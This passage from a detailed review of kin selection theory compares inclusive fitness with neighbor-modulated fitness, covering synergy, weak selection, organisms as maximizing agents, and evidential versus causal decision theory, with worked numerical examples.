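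Regression can be accurate without identifying causes. *Expanded Social Fitness and Hamilton's Rule for Kin, Kith, and Kind* (Queller 2011) adds the phase of the moon to a regression of fitness on genes. The result is a valid but useless version of Hamilton's rule, with a "moony relatedness" between genes and the moon. *The inclusive fitness controversy* discusses a less fanciful example from critics of the theory, in which a "hanger-on" trait makes animals seek out partners that already have high fitness. The regression gives a positive benefit, *b*, although the trait doesn't increase anyone's reproduction.

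Birch accepts the criticism but still finds the regression version useful for classifying explanations. For example, if a behavior reduces the actor's lifetime reproduction and still spreads, the explanation must involve benefits to related recipients or some process other than selection among organisms. This use doesn't require *b* and *c* to measure the effects that individual animals cause.

### A separate term for synergy

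Queller prefers to leave *b* and *c* alone and add a third term. For pairs, his condition for a behavior to spread is

−*c* + *rb* + *sd* > 0

The new coefficient, *s*, measures how well an animal's genes predict that both it and its partner will perform the behavior:

*s* = Cov(*G*, *yz*) / Cov(*G*, *y*)

where *G* is the animal's genetic value for the trait. In the alarm-call population, *s* is simply the proportion of callers with a calling partner, 3/4. The condition gives −1 + 2 − 1.5 = −0.5, as it should. If callers became more common, *s* would rise, but the cost, benefit and synergy would still be 1, 4 and −2.

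Queller calls selection through the third term "kind selection", because the behavior affects others differently depending on whether they share it. One of his examples is bacteria that release a poison and carry the antidote. The poison kills cells that lack these genes, which leaves resources for those that have them. Another is a pair of ant queens that start a colony together. If one dies before the first workers hatch, the other inherits her brood, an advantage a solitary queen lacks. Synergy is positive here and negative for the alarm callers.

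He separates the terms mainly to show what causes the change. Only some callers suffer the extra loss, which a single average for all callers hides. He also argues that the third term is sometimes needed for accuracy. If calling depends on many genes, some callers have more of them than others. When partners are relatives, the callers with the most such genes are also the most likely to have a calling partner, and therefore to suffer the loss. A formula based only on the two animals' behavior leaves out this association and can give the wrong answer.

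A regression on the genes themselves avoids the problem, but biologists seldom know which genes are involved. Queller suspects that the ordinary rule is usually a good approximation. In larger groups, his expanded rule may need further terms for combinations of three or more individuals.

The third term also leaves open which animal should get the credit or blame for synergy. In a pair of callers, each has 2 fewer offspring than the separate effects would give it, and this shortfall would disappear if either stopped calling. Queller notes that theorists have traditionally assigned such effects to the actor's own offspring in most models of frequency-dependent behavior, but to the partner for genes that help only other carriers.

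The alarm callers' average score depends on how losses are assigned. Assigning each loss to the partner whose call was less useful gives 5.25, as before. Dividing each loss equally gives 4.875, and assigning it to the animal that suffers it gives 4.5. Silent animals score 5 in every case, so only the last method produces the correct gap of −0.5. But this method leaves the loss where it was in the recipient-centered count. A caller therefore scores 4 with a calling partner and 6 with a silent one, although stripping was meant to remove the effects of neighbors' behavior.

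Birch concludes that there is no principled way to assign synergy to one individual, since no single individual controls it. He regards this as a technical problem for neighbor-modulated fitness, because a modeler can add a term for joint effects to the recipient's total, but as a conceptual problem for inclusive fitness as Hamilton defined it. He expects synergy to be common in nature, particularly where several animals work on a task that none could complete alone.

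### An equal split

Wild and West nevertheless divide synergy equally between actor and recipient, on the assumption that selection is weak. Their model has pairs in which either, both or neither may cooperate, in a population with limited mixing. Let *m* measure mixing, from near 0 for almost none to 1 for complete mixing. The synergy left after local competition is

*S* = *d* − (1 − *m*)(*b* − *c* + *d*)

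and cooperation is the more common behavior in the long run when

(−*c* + *S*/2) + *r*(*b* + *S*/2) > 0

If we leave out local competition, the alarm-call payoffs and a relatedness of one-half give (−1 − 1) + (4 − 1)/2 = −0.5. Dividing each pair's actual loss gives −0.125 instead. The results differ because Wild and West add half of the synergy to the average effects of calling, including calls to silent partners.

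Their result matches the regression because *k* is 1/2 when the gene's frequency is one-half, whatever the relatedness. Because *k* rises linearly with frequency, a fixed share of one-half can also represent a longer period if the frequency spends as much time above one-half as below it.

But a long-run result doesn't always give the direction of change at a particular moment. Suppose a caller gains 2.5 from its partner's call instead of 2, so that *d* is −1.5. The equal split gives −0.125, so silence should be more common in the long run. Yet the callers' actual lead is 0.25 − 0.75p̄, which is positive while fewer than a third of the animals are callers.

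Wild and West deny that they combined the payoffs arbitrarily to preserve Hamilton's rule. They say the two bracketed quantities are the average effects a regression would find. They also like the equal split because it is simple. In a termite colony whose queen has mated once, this split divides the benefit of each worker's help equally between that worker and the queen.

They recognize that weak selection may seem a strange assumption for termites, since queens reproduce so much more than workers. They answer that this difference probably didn't arise through a single mutation. Early in the process, the castes may have been barely distinct and differed only slightly in how much they reproduced. This history is plausible, but the model provides no evidence for it.

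### Actors that carry no copy of the gene

The two counts also differ when some actors don't have the gene. In *Multivariate Analysis of Correlated Selection and Kin Selection*, Frank (1997) considers an individual whose neighbors are unrelated to it or belong to another species. The recipient-centered count works as usual if carriers of a gene for cooperation tend to have cooperative neighbors. The actor-centered count gives a carrier no credit for helping these neighbors because its relatedness to them is zero. It also has no obvious way to credit the neighbors for their help, since they have no version of the gene. Frank concludes that the recipient-centered method is more general.

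Taylor and colleagues examine this claim with a model of a host and a parasite. A gene makes the host cooperate with the parasite. Cooperating directly lowers the host's fitness, but the parasite responds by doing less damage. The parasite is an actor, but it can't be a recipient in a count of host genes because it doesn't carry any. An inclusive-fitness calculation normally starts with an actor that behaves unusually because of its own genotype, so it can't start with the parasite.

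Let *P* be the host's level of cooperation, *P*₁ the parasite's restraint and *G* the host's genotype. The recipient-centered calculation, in the form that Taylor and colleagues expect Frank would use, is

(∂*W*/∂*P*) cov(*G*, *P*) + (∂*W*/∂*P*₁) cov(*G*, *P*₁)

Dividing by cov(*G*, *P*) makes the weight on the first effect 1, the host's relatedness to itself. The weight on the second effect becomes cov(*G*, *P*₁)/cov(*G*, *P*), which has the same form as relatedness, but its numerator is the covariance between a host's gene and a parasite's behavior.

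Taylor and colleagues prefer to treat the parasite's response as one of the ways the host affects itself. They write *P*₁ as a function of *P*, so that the total effect of the host's behavior on its own fitness is

∂*W*/∂*P* + (∂*W*/∂*P*₁)(d*P*₁/d*P*)

The host is now the only actor, and its relatedness to itself is 1. Suppose each unit of cooperation reduces the host's offspring by 1, each unit of restraint by the parasite increases them by 4, and the parasite responds to each unit of cooperation with half a unit of restraint. Both calculations give −1 + 4 × 1/2 = 1, but the 1/2 is a statistical association in the first and the strength of the parasite's response in the second.

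Queller accepts this treatment as correct but thinks it conceals the social interaction. His "kith selection" term multiplies the actor's effect on its partner by a feedback coefficient, which measures how much the actor gains in return. His example is a lichen, in which an alga supplies carbon and a fungus supplies nitrogen. An alga that produces more carbon may make its fungus fitter, and a fitter fungus may provide more nitrogen. The alga's effect on the fungus then counts in an actor-centered calculation even though the two share no relevant genes.

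Both actor-centered solutions work only if the actor's behavior causes the partner's. Suppose that hosts with the gene happen to live where parasites are milder, and that the parasites don't respond to cooperation. The gene would still be associated with higher fitness, so the recipient-centered count would correctly show it spreading, but it would be a mistake to treat the parasites' restraint as an effect of the host's behavior. Frank's argument that the recipient-centered count is more general is strongest here, although the count wouldn't show that cooperation helps the host.

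Frank's main example, the claim that a shared environment affects sex ratios in the same way as kinship, is less convincing. His formula multiplies the association between a mother's genes and her own sex ratio by the association between her sex ratio and the patch's average. This is valid if neighbors respond to her sex ratio. But if the weather, say, affects all the mothers alike, a gene that changes one mother's sex ratio doesn't change her neighbors'. With two unrelated mothers, the gene still predicts only its carrier's half of the patch average, so the stable proportion of sons stays at about one-quarter, however similar the weather makes their broods. The recipient-centered method covers nongenetic associations between neighbors only if the gene under study predicts the neighbors' behavior.

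### Accuracy, generality and weak selection

In 1983, John Maynard Smith contrasted "the exact 'neighbour-modulated fitness' approach" with "the more intuitive 'inclusive fitness' method", but he recommended inclusive fitness because he found it easier to apply. Birch quotes this alongside Frank's later judgment that inclusive fitness is "more limited and more likely to cause confusion". The alarm-caller example supports Maynard Smith's description of neighbour-modulated fitness as exact, since adding up the offspring of callers and silent animals gives the right answer without any adjustment. The usual reply is that inclusive fitness is also accurate when selection acts on small differences in behavior.

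Suppose nobody calls, and a rare mutation makes its carriers call with a small probability *δ*. Calling lowers a carrier's expected number of offspring by *δ* and raises its partner's by 4*δ*, which counts as 2*δ* after weighting by a relatedness of 1/2. The actor-centered count gives the mutation a lead of *δ*. The true lead is *δ* − *δ*², because half of the carriers have a partner with the mutation, and with probability *δ*² both animals call and each loses 2 offspring. If carriers call one time in a hundred, the actor-centered count is wrong by 1 percent. If they always call, the true lead is zero, so the error equals the whole predicted lead.

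The same reasoning applies to a small increase in calling when everyone calls with probability *q*. Each unit of increase lowers the caller's fitness by 1 + 2*q* and raises its partner's by 4 − 2*q*, so the total is −(1 + 2*q*) + (4 − 2*q*)/2 = 1 − 3*q*. Selection on small changes therefore raises calling until each animal calls one time in three. Taylor and Frank's method gives the same expression, and so the same stable value.

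That method also relies on small differences. If every animal calls one time in ten, the method gives 1 − 0.3 = 0.7, so selection favors a slightly higher rate. But if one animal in ten always calls and the rest never do, callers have 0.1 fewer offspring on average than silent animals. Differentiating neighbor-modulated fitness is therefore no more accurate than using inclusive fitness with small changes. Maynard Smith's claim holds for a full count of each type's offspring, but not for differentiation, the shortcut that made the recipient-centered approach popular.

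Critics regard weak selection as an ad hoc assumption, as doubtful as the ones it is meant to justify. Birch replies that Hamilton had independent reasons for it. Like R. A. Fisher, Hamilton thought that complex adaptations develop through many mutations of small effect. Fisher compared the process to focusing a microscope by turning a knob without knowing which way to turn. A tiny turn has about a 50 percent chance of improving the focus, but a large one will probably overshoot even in the right direction.

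Motoo Kimura later pointed out, however, that small improvements are more easily lost by chance in a finite population than large ones. Allen Orr then showed that the mutations that become established while a population is far from the optimum are typically much larger than Fisher thought, and that they become smaller as it gets closer. The assumption of weak selection is therefore easier to defend for the refinement of an existing behavior than for its first appearance. The difference could be considerable for alarm calling, where small mutations lead to a population in which everyone calls a third of the time, but a gene that makes its carriers always call would never spread.

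Weak selection does less to answer the claim about generality. However small a mutation in the host is, the parasite doesn't carry the host's gene, so any association between that gene and the parasite's behavior still has to come from a response or some other source. Frank (2013), in *Natural selection. VII. History and interpretation of kin selection theory*, attributes much of the controversy to the fact that one can always divide a total effect into causes in more than one way, depending on one's goals. Birch agrees that neighbor-modulated fitness applies to more cases but doesn't think this is a reason to give up inclusive fitness, which includes only effects the actor causes.

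## Control: which quantity can be an organism's goal

Biologists who prefer inclusive fitness despite its narrower range often do so because they like to think of an animal as choosing its behavior in pursuit of a goal. They hold that inclusive fitness can be that goal but neighbor-modulated fitness can't. Hamilton suggested this in 1964 when he wrote that each organism should appear to be "attempting to maximize its inclusive fitness". West and Gardner (2013), in *Adaptation and Inclusive Fitness*, call inclusive fitness the quantity organisms should appear designed to maximize, and they reject the view that it is just one accounting method among many. Paternotte (2020) describes the idea that organisms maximize inclusive fitness as probably the most widely believed claim of its kind in evolutionary theory.

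The idea that an organism has a goal comes from economics, where models treat people as choosing whichever option gives them the most utility. Alan Grafen called the biological version the "individual-as-maximizing-agent analogy". It means that a bee, for example, behaves as an agent with a certain goal would behave if it had the same options, even if the bee doesn't calculate anything. The quantity the agent maximizes is called its maximand.

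A quantity must meet two conditions to be an organism's maximand. First, natural selection must favor behavior that increases it, or evolution wouldn't produce organisms that seem to pursue it. Second, the organism must control it, meaning that the organism's own behavior determines whether the quantity goes up or down. According to Grafen, West, Gardner and Birch, inclusive fitness meets both conditions when effects are additive, while neighbor-modulated fitness meets only the first.

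Birch explains the difference by taking the organism's point of view. Inclusive fitness contains only effects that the organism causes, so it makes sense to ask how to behave to increase it. Neighbor-modulated fitness also contains help that the neighbors control. Which genotypes tend to go with good outcomes is a question about "statistical auspiciousness", not about what an actor should do. Kramer and Meunier likewise name control as the main conceptual advantage of inclusive fitness.

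### One altruist stops helping

Suppose a randomly chosen altruist in the 800 pairs stops helping, while its partner and everyone else behave as before. It gains the 1 offspring it gave up by helping, so on average its neighbor-modulated fitness rises from 7 to 8. Its inclusive fitness falls from 6 to 5, because it gains 1 offspring but loses the credit of 2 for helping its partner.

Selection favors altruists in this population. An organism that acted to increase its own number of offspring would stop helping, and selection would disfavor it. One that acted to increase its inclusive fitness would keep helping.

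The figure of 8 is higher than the average for either type because an altruist that stops helping still has an altruist's neighbors, three-quarters of whom help, but no longer bears the cost of helping.

If the same organisms pair up at random, relatedness is zero and selection opposes altruism. In that case, an altruist that stops helping raises its neighbor-modulated fitness from 6 to 7 and its inclusive fitness from 4 to 5, so either goal would lead it to stop. An organism that maximized its own offspring with its neighbors' behavior fixed would never give up offspring to help another, however closely related. Its behavior would match what selection favors only where selection opposes helping.

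In *Inclusive fitness is an indispensable approximation for understanding organismal design*, Levin and Grafen go further, saying that an organism can't adjust its neighbor-modulated fitness at all, because that fitness depends on its partners' genotypes. They compare it to being in a group of four, which no individual can bring about alone, and contrast this with having a tendency to join groups.

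This is an overstatement, since the altruist in the test did change its neighbor-modulated fitness by 1. But altruists come out ahead because of the help they receive, which the altruist couldn't change. The only part of its neighbor-modulated fitness that it controls is the cost of helping, which on its own would always favor stopping.

### Selection for altruism and selection of altruists

In 1984, the philosopher Elliott Sober distinguished selection for a property from selection of the objects that have it. There is selection for a property when having it causes success in survival and reproduction. There is selection of a kind of object when selection makes that kind more common, whatever the reason. For example, hearts pump blood and also make a thumping sound. There was selection of organs that thump, but only because there was selection for pumping. Sober observed that a trait seems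 to count as an adaptation only if there was selection for it.

Birch uses this distinction to describe the problem that altruism posed before Hamilton. Altruism lowers the altruist's own reproduction, so it apparently couldn't be selected for or be an adaptation. But if it wasn't an adaptation, biologists had no explanation for it.

Birch argues that Hamilton's two measures give different solutions to this problem. In terms of neighbor-modulated fitness, there is selection for having helpful neighbors. Altruists become more common because they tend to have such neighbors, so there is selection of altruists but no selection for altruism. As in the test above, his evidence is that an individual that could suppress its altruism without changing its surroundings would have more offspring. In terms of inclusive fitness, helping relatives contributes to the actor's own success, so there can be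 selection for altruism, and altruism can be an adaptation.

However, Sober's definition refers to success in survival and reproduction, and helping reduces the helper's own reproduction. Birch's conclusion therefore depends on counting effects on relatives as part of the helper's success.

The 800 pairs show why this is reasonable. If nobody helped, the two types would have 4,000 offspring each. Each act of helping reduces the helper's offspring by 1 altruist and increases its partner's by 4, of which 3 are altruists on average. That adds a net 2 altruists and 1 non-altruist. Over 800 acts, the totals rise to 5,600 and 4,800, matching the original count. With random pairing, each act would instead add 1 altruist and 2 non-altruists, and the gene's frequency would fall.

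Helping is thus a cause of the gene's spread, as well as a sign of having good neighbors. A biologist who counts fitness from the recipient's side can accept this too. Using inclusive fitness means also choosing to credit the effect to the individual helper.

### Predicting change and judging improvement

Birch (2019), in *Inclusive Fitness as a Criterion for Improvement*, gives a further reason for crediting the helper. He argues that biologists want a measure of fitness for two purposes. One is to predict whether a gene will become more common in the short run. The other is to judge whether each of many small changes improves the organism, over the much longer time selection takes to build something as complex as an eye.

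To judge improvement, Birch looks for a property of an individual organism such that selection favors a new mutation if and only if the mutation increases that property. This must hold at every step, even as the environment, the population and the traits under selection change. A measure of improvement only has to give the correct direction of selection, so it can be less exact than one used to predict gene frequencies.

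A measure can predict changes in gene frequency well but be useless as an organism's goal. One example is the exponential growth rate of a genotype, which population geneticists often use. An individual organism has no exponential growth rate, so it would make no sense to say that a change to its eyes was an improvement because it raised that rate.

Birch illustrates the second job with a social strategy that evolves in three stages. Selection first improves what the actor does for itself, then increases the help it gives to relatives, and finally reduces the cost of that help. The table adds invented numbers to his example, with a relatedness of one-half.

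| Change favored by selection | Effect on actor's offspring | Effect on relatives' offspring | Effect on inclusive fitness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actor finds more food for itself | +0.10 | 0 | +0.10 |
| Actor gives relatives more food | −0.05 | +0.20 | +0.05 |
| Actor gives the same food at less cost | +0.02 | 0 | +0.02 |

Only inclusive fitness increases with all three changes. The second change reduces the actor's own reproduction, and the other two don't affect its relatives' reproduction, so neither quantity can be the standard for all three. Birch's argument requires each mutation to change behavior only slightly, because with larger changes inclusive fitness can give the wrong direction of selection when effects interact.

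The average neighbor-modulated fitness of carriers also rises at every stage. In the second stage, carriers lose 0.05 offspring by giving food and gain 0.10 on average by receiving it, for a net gain of 0.05. But the food a carrier gives doesn't cause the food it receives, so neighbor-modulated fitness fails Birch's condition about causes. He acknowledges that a causal measure was likely to fit the role best, because he had defined the role in causal terms. He also accepts that the best predictors of gene frequencies may be purely statistical, and that it is equally legitimate to call these "fitness".

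A complex trait usually depends on many genes, so selection has to push them in the same direction. West and Gardner argue that common ancestry makes this possible. Two individuals may be similar at one gene for many reasons, but recent common ancestry makes them similar across the genome. Selection on different genes then favors the same tradeoff between an organism's own offspring and a relative's. This is one reason to assign the goal to the organism and not to each of its genes.

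This does not guarantee that organisms maximize their inclusive fitness. In Hamilton's original model, average inclusive fitness rises to a local maximum when a single gene affects behavior. Birch notes that population geneticists have since found many counterexamples to the general idea that selection maximizes average fitness. Chance, a changing environment or interactions between genes can prevent average fitness from rising.

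Grafen's Formal Darwinism project is his attempt to prove a closer connection between selection and maximization by linking equations for gene frequencies to equations for an agent's best choice. He concludes that biologists should generally expect something close to maximization. Birch replies that Grafen's framework assumes no mutation, although complex traits can't evolve without new mutations. The proofs therefore can't show how often selection produces organisms that come close to the maximum.

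Some critics of inclusive fitness, including Allen, Nowak and Wilson, deny that a universal maximand exists. *The inclusive fitness controversy* agrees that no quantity is maximized in all populations at all times, but defends a limited use of the idea. Anyone who thinks that complex traits evolve through small improvements needs some standard of improvement, even if many populations never improve much by that standard.

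### What a field biologist can see

Levin and Grafen also make a practical case for inclusive fitness. Biologists in the field can usually see which animals help and how many offspring each has, but they seldom know which animals carry a gene for helping. In their model, only one member of each group, chosen at random, gets an opportunity to help.

We can adapt the 800 pairs in the same way. Suppose one member of each pair, chosen at random, gets an opportunity to help, and altruists take it while non-altruists don't. Half of the 800 altruists get the opportunity, so there are 400 acts of helping.

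| What the animal did | Number | Offspring each | Altruists among them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helped | 400 | 4 | 400 |
| Received help | 400 | 9 | 300 |
| Neither | 800 | 5 | 100 |

The biologist can see everything except the last column. Helpers have 1 fewer offspring than uninvolved animals, so *c* is 1. Recipients have 4 more, so *b* is 4. If family records give a relatedness of one-half, *rb* − *c* is 1, and the biologist can conclude that selection favors helping.

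Offspring numbers alone would suggest the opposite. Helpers have 4 offspring each, while all the other animals average about 6.3. To calculate the neighbor-modulated fitness of the two types, the biologist would have to know that 300 of the recipients and 100 of the uninvolved animals also carry the gene. Altruists would then average 6 offspring and non-altruists 5.5. (The formula for recipients in Levin and Grafen's model mistakenly includes the chance that a recipient is also the actor, but correcting it doesn't affect their argument.)

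Even with the genetic information, higher average fitness among carriers wouldn't show why the gene was spreading. Levin and Grafen point out that the cause could be social behavior, disease resistance or a liver enzyme. Inclusive fitness focuses on how one animal affects another's reproduction. It also suggests predictions, such as how much food a cub should leave for its sibling.

The estimates of *b* and *c* assume that helpers would otherwise have had as many offspring as uninvolved animals. If weak animals were more likely to help, for instance, the comparison would exaggerate the cost. Levin and Grafen also say that field studies usually adopt, as a working assumption, that organisms maximize inclusive fitness, and don't test it because a test would require genetic information that biologists lack.

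This is a good reason to use inclusive fitness in the field, but it would be weaker if biologists could easily identify the genes behind social behavior. It also doesn't show that neighbor-modulated fitness couldn't be an agent's goal.

### A choice as evidence

In the test with one altruist, the partner's behavior stayed the same whatever the altruist did. But relatives tend to behave alike, so an agent could treat its own choice as evidence of what its partner will do.

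Philosophers disagree about whether a rational agent should reason this way. Kment's *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination* summarizes the two main positions. Evidential decision theory judges an option by how strongly choosing it indicates good outcomes, and causal decision theory judges it by what the agent believes it would cause.

Suppose an evidential decision maker in the original 800 pairs cares only about its own offspring. If it helps, its partner probably helps too, so it expects 7 offspring from helping and 6 from not helping, and it helps. With random pairing, it would expect 6 from helping and 7 from not helping, and it wouldn't help. In both populations it chooses the behavior that selection favors, because the numbers it compares are the average neighbor-modulated fitnesses of the two types. Neighbor-modulated fitness can therefore guide an agent, provided that agency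 doesn't require causal control.

The philosopher Brian Skyrms had already connected this kind of reasoning with evolution in *Darwin Meets the Logic of Decision*, where he argued that Richard Jeffrey's decision theory provides the right mathematics for games in which partners don't meet at random. Jeffrey's theory weights each outcome by its probability given the chosen act, whereas Leonard Savage's older theory uses the same probabilities whatever the agent does.

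Skyrms (2002), in *Altruism, Inclusive Fitness, and “The Logic of Decision”*, derives Hamilton's rule from Jeffrey's formula. Cooperation has the higher expected fitness when

[pr(C|C) − pr(C|D)] × benefit > cost

Here pr(C|C) is the probability that a cooperator's partner cooperates, and pr(C|D) is the probability that a non-cooperator's partner does. Relatedness is the difference between them, which is 3/4 − 1/4 = 1/2 in the 800 pairs. Savage's method would give every organism a one-half chance of having a helpful partner, so helping would lead to 6 offspring and not helping to 7. The correlation between partners raises the number for helpers by 1, to 7, and lowers the number for non-helpers by 1, to 6.

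Skyrms concludes that inclusive fitness and ordinary expected fitness are the same quantity calculated in different ways. Hamilton's definition doesn't support this, since it gives 6 and 5. The two match if one removes only the extra help that results from the correlation, much as Wild and West remove only departures from average behavior.

Skyrms's explanation is that the real players in evolutionary game theory are strategies, and the average cooperator gives as much extra help as it gets. This holds on average, but an altruist with an unhelpful partner gives its partner 4 offspring and gets none in return. The argument from control is about such individuals. Skyrms himself quotes Hamilton's later remark that "it is not our genes but we" who make decisions, which is why Hamilton was pleased to have found a measure for individuals.

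The case for treating correlation as a kind of control is strongest when partners are exactly alike. *Can you control the past?* imagines two copies of a deterministic program that receive the same inputs and play a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by not cooperating, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if neither does. Because the copies always make the same choice, the essay argues that each can in a sense control the other without any causal contact. Clones are the closest biological equivalent. The organisms in the 800 pairs are a weaker case, because those that help have a helpful partner with probability 3/4, and those that don't help still have one with probability 1/4.

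### The causal reply

A causal decision theorist would answer that relatives behave alike because they inherited the same genes, and that an organism can't change its partner's genes by changing its own behavior. Philosophers often illustrate this with an imaginary gene that causes both a taste for smoking and lung cancer. If smoking itself were harmless, giving it up would be evidence that one lacks the gene but wouldn't prevent cancer.

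The evidential agent's choice also depends on what it knows. Suppose an altruist knows that it has the gene but can still decide whether to help on a particular occasion. It then learns nothing new about its partner from its decision. The probability that its partner helps is 3/4 either way, so it expects a fitness of 7 if it helps and 8 if it doesn't, and it doesn't help. An agent that cares about inclusive fitness would help whether or not it knew its own genes.

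A defender of the evidential view could reply that the organism is an agent only in the biologist's description, so the biologist can choose what knowledge to attribute to it. The comparison between 7 and 6 also has a causal meaning, although it isn't about an individual's choice. In their derivation, Taylor and Frank imagined changing one copy of a gene together with all the copies that share its recent ancestry. If the similarity in the 800 pairs comes from common ancestry, an altruist's partner has the same ancestral copy half the time. Changing that copy in their ancestor so that it no longer led to helping would reduce the altruist's chance of receiving help from 3/4 to 1/4 and its average number of offspring from 7 to 6. But no living individual can make this change through its behavior.

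In *Hamilton Meets Causal Decision Theory*, Martens (2019) defends inclusive fitness by comparing it with causal decision theory. He argues that the causal meaning of the direct-fitness approach is fundamentally ambiguous, and that only inclusive fitness unambiguously divides the relevant variables into causes.

In the host and parasite example, the same factor of 1/2 could stand for an association or a response. Between relatives, it could stand for shared genes or a partner's response, and an organism can influence only the response. An actor-centered calculation has to distinguish the two because it counts a response as an effect of the actor's behavior and shared genes as relatedness.

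This shows that inclusive fitness suits a causal agent, but it doesn't show that every agent must be causal. A causal agent helps relatives because it values their offspring, in this example half as much as its own. An evidential agent can value only its own offspring and still help, because relatedness affects what it expects its partner to do. The next table shows how much better or worse helping looks than not helping under each combination of goal and expectation, for the original cost of 1 and for a cost of 2.5.

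| The agent's goal | Partner's behavior | Advantage of helping, *c* = 1 | Advantage of helping, *c* = 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own offspring | Held fixed | −1 | −2.5 |
| Own offspring | Inferred from own choice | 1 | −0.5 |
| Inclusive fitness | Held fixed | 1 | −0.5 |
| Own offspring plus half of what it adds to its partner's | Inferred from own choice | 3 | 1.5 |

Altruists' fitness advantage over non-altruists is 1 at the lower cost and −0.5 at the higher one, so selection favors helping only at the lower cost. The agent makes the right choice in both cases if it accounts for relatedness once, in either its goal or its expectations. If it accounts for relatedness in neither, it never helps. If it does so in both, it counts the benefit twice and helps even when selection opposes helping. The same error arises from comparing the inclusive fitness of altruists and non-altruists without first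 removing the effects of the help they receive.

The claim that only inclusive fitness can be an organism's goal therefore rests on an idea of agency in which an individual chooses by considering what its own behavior causes. Decision theory doesn't settle whether that idea is right. Kment says that Newcomb cases, in which an option is good news about something it can't affect, support causal decision theory, but that examples devised by Arif Ahmed support evidential decision theory. *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* (Huttegger 2023) begins with Aristotle's remark that we deliberate about things in our power, which fits the causal view.

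The causal view also corresponds to an experiment, which gives biologists their own reason to prefer it. If a researcher prevented one altruist from helping, the altruist would have 1 more offspring and its partner 4 fewer. Inclusive fitness adds up these effects. The experiment wouldn't change how likely the partner is to help, whereas the evidential comparison supposes that the partner would be less likely to.

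The evidential agent does better, however, when effects interact. Among the alarm callers, it would expect 5.5 offspring from calling and 6 from staying silent, so it would stay silent, as selection favors. The actor-centered count wrongly favored calling. In *Hamilton's rule, inclusive fitness maximization, and the goal of individual behaviour*, Okasha and Martens (2016) prefer a payoff function for such games that Levin and Grafen identify as neighbor-modulated fitness under another name.

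## What the organism would have to maximize when effects interact

With additive effects, helping changes inclusive fitness by *rb* − *c*, whatever the partner does, so an agent that maximizes inclusive fitness does best to help exactly when *rb* > *c*. When effects interact, the value of helping depends on the partner's behavior, and it isn't obvious that maximizing any single payoff function would lead an agent to do what selection favors. Okasha and Martens devised a test for candidate functions.

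### A test for proposed goals

The test describes the same situation in two ways. In the evolutionary version, each organism inherits a type, helper or non-helper, and meets a partner to whom it has a constant relatedness *r*. We then calculate which type takes over. In the rational version, two players each choose whether to help, and each tries to maximize its own payoff. Game theory predicts that they will reach a Nash equilibrium, a pair of choices in which neither player could do better by changing only its own choice.

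A proposed payoff passes the test if its equilibria match the results of selection. For example, if helpers always take over, mutual helping should be the only equilibrium. If selection keeps both types in the population, each player should help, at equilibrium, with a probability equal to the proportion of helpers.

The payoff may depend on the cost, benefit, synergy and relatedness, but not on how common the gene is. This restriction excludes the regression coefficients that keep Hamilton's rule valid under synergy, because they change as the gene spreads. Okasha and Martens argue that a link between selection and an organism's goal would be trivial if the goal could change with the population.

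Let *V*(*x*, *y*) be the change in an organism's own number of offspring when it does *x* and its partner does *y*. This quantity fails the test even when effects are additive, since an agent that maximized its own offspring would never help. Okasha and Martens compare two alternatives:

- the weighted-sum payoff, *V*(*x*, *y*) + *rV*(*y*, *x*)
- the Grafen 1979 payoff, (1 − *r*)*V*(*x*, *y*) + *rV*(*x*, *x*)

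The weighted-sum payoff is the player's own payoff plus relatedness times its partner's payoff. Okasha and Martens define inclusive fitness this way. The Grafen 1979 payoff, which Alan Grafen suggested, includes only the player's own offspring. It averages what the player gets from its partner's actual behavior and what it would get if the partner did the same as the player.

Both payoffs pass the test when effects are additive, because helping then changes either one by *rb* − *c*. Their totals differ only by an amount that depends on what the partner does, which is the same whichever option the player chooses. Hamilton's original measure, which excludes all effects of the social environment on the player, passes for the same reason. The additive case therefore doesn't show that inclusive fitness is the only possible goal.

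### A helping game with synergy

Suppose relatedness is 1/2, the benefit of help is 4, the cost is 3, and each member of a pair gains another 4 if both help. Two helpers then gain 4 − 3 + 4 = 5 offspring each. The table gives both payoffs for every combination.

| Player | Partner | Own offspring, *V* | Weighted-sum payoff | Grafen 1979 payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helps | Helps | 5 | 7.5 | 5 |
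| Helps | Doesn't help | −3 | −1 | 1 |
| Doesn't help | Helps | 4 | 2.5 | 2 |
| Doesn't help | Doesn't help | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When helpers are very rare, half of them still have a helper as partner, because relatedness is 1/2. Their average gain is therefore (5 − 3)/2 = 1, while almost all non-helpers gain nothing. Helpers spread, as they do whenever *r*(*b* + *d*) is greater than *c*. Here *r*(*b* + *d*) is 4 and *c* is 3. As helpers become more common, their advantage grows, and eventually everyone helps.

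With the weighted-sum payoff, an agent whose partner doesn't help gets −1 for helping and 0 for not helping. The payoff therefore wrongly allows an equilibrium in which neither agent helps, as well as one in which both do. With the Grafen 1979 payoff, helping is better by 1 if the partner doesn't help and by 3 if it does, so mutual helping is the only equilibrium, which agrees with selection.

Without the synergy, helping is worse by 1 under both payoffs, whatever the partner does, and selection removes it.

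The weighted-sum payoff can also be wrong in the other direction. The next table varies the cost and leaves everything else the same.

| Cost, *c* | Result of selection | Equilibria, weighted-sum payoff | Equilibria, Grafen 1979 payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Everyone helps | Both help | Both help |
| 3 | Everyone helps | Both help, or neither does | Both help |
| 5 | Depends on the starting frequency | Both help, or neither does | Both help, or neither does |
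| 7 | Nobody helps | Both help, or neither does | Neither helps |
| 9 | Nobody helps | Neither helps | Neither helps |

At a cost of 7, selection eliminates helpers however common they are, but two agents with the weighted-sum payoff could keep helping each other. At a cost of 5, helpers spread only if they already make up more than half of the population. Both payoffs have a third equilibrium at this cost, in which each player helps half the time.

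The Grafen 1979 payoff works because it reproduces the average number of offspring of each type. One can think of a helper's partner as a copy of the helper with probability *r* and a random member of the population otherwise. If a fraction *p* of the population helps, the helpers' lead is

*rb* − *c* + *d*[*r* + (1 − *r*)*p*]

and the Grafen 1979 payoff gives exactly this advantage to a player whose partner helps with probability *p*. The weighted-sum payoff gives

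*rb* − *c* + *d*(1 + *r*)*p*

The two expressions are equal when *d* is zero or *p* is one-half. When helpers are rare, the weighted-sum payoff leaves out nearly all of the synergy, because it is calculated as if the player's partner behaved like everyone else.

Okasha and Martens conclude that behavior can be adaptive without maximizing inclusive fitness, and that the Grafen 1979 payoff would be useful to field biologists in more cases. They leave open whether this holds for larger groups, organisms with two sets of genes or populations in which relatives compete locally. Their argument also requires relatedness to stay constant. In some models it changes as the population evolves, and an organism maximizing a payoff that contains *r* would then have a changing goal.

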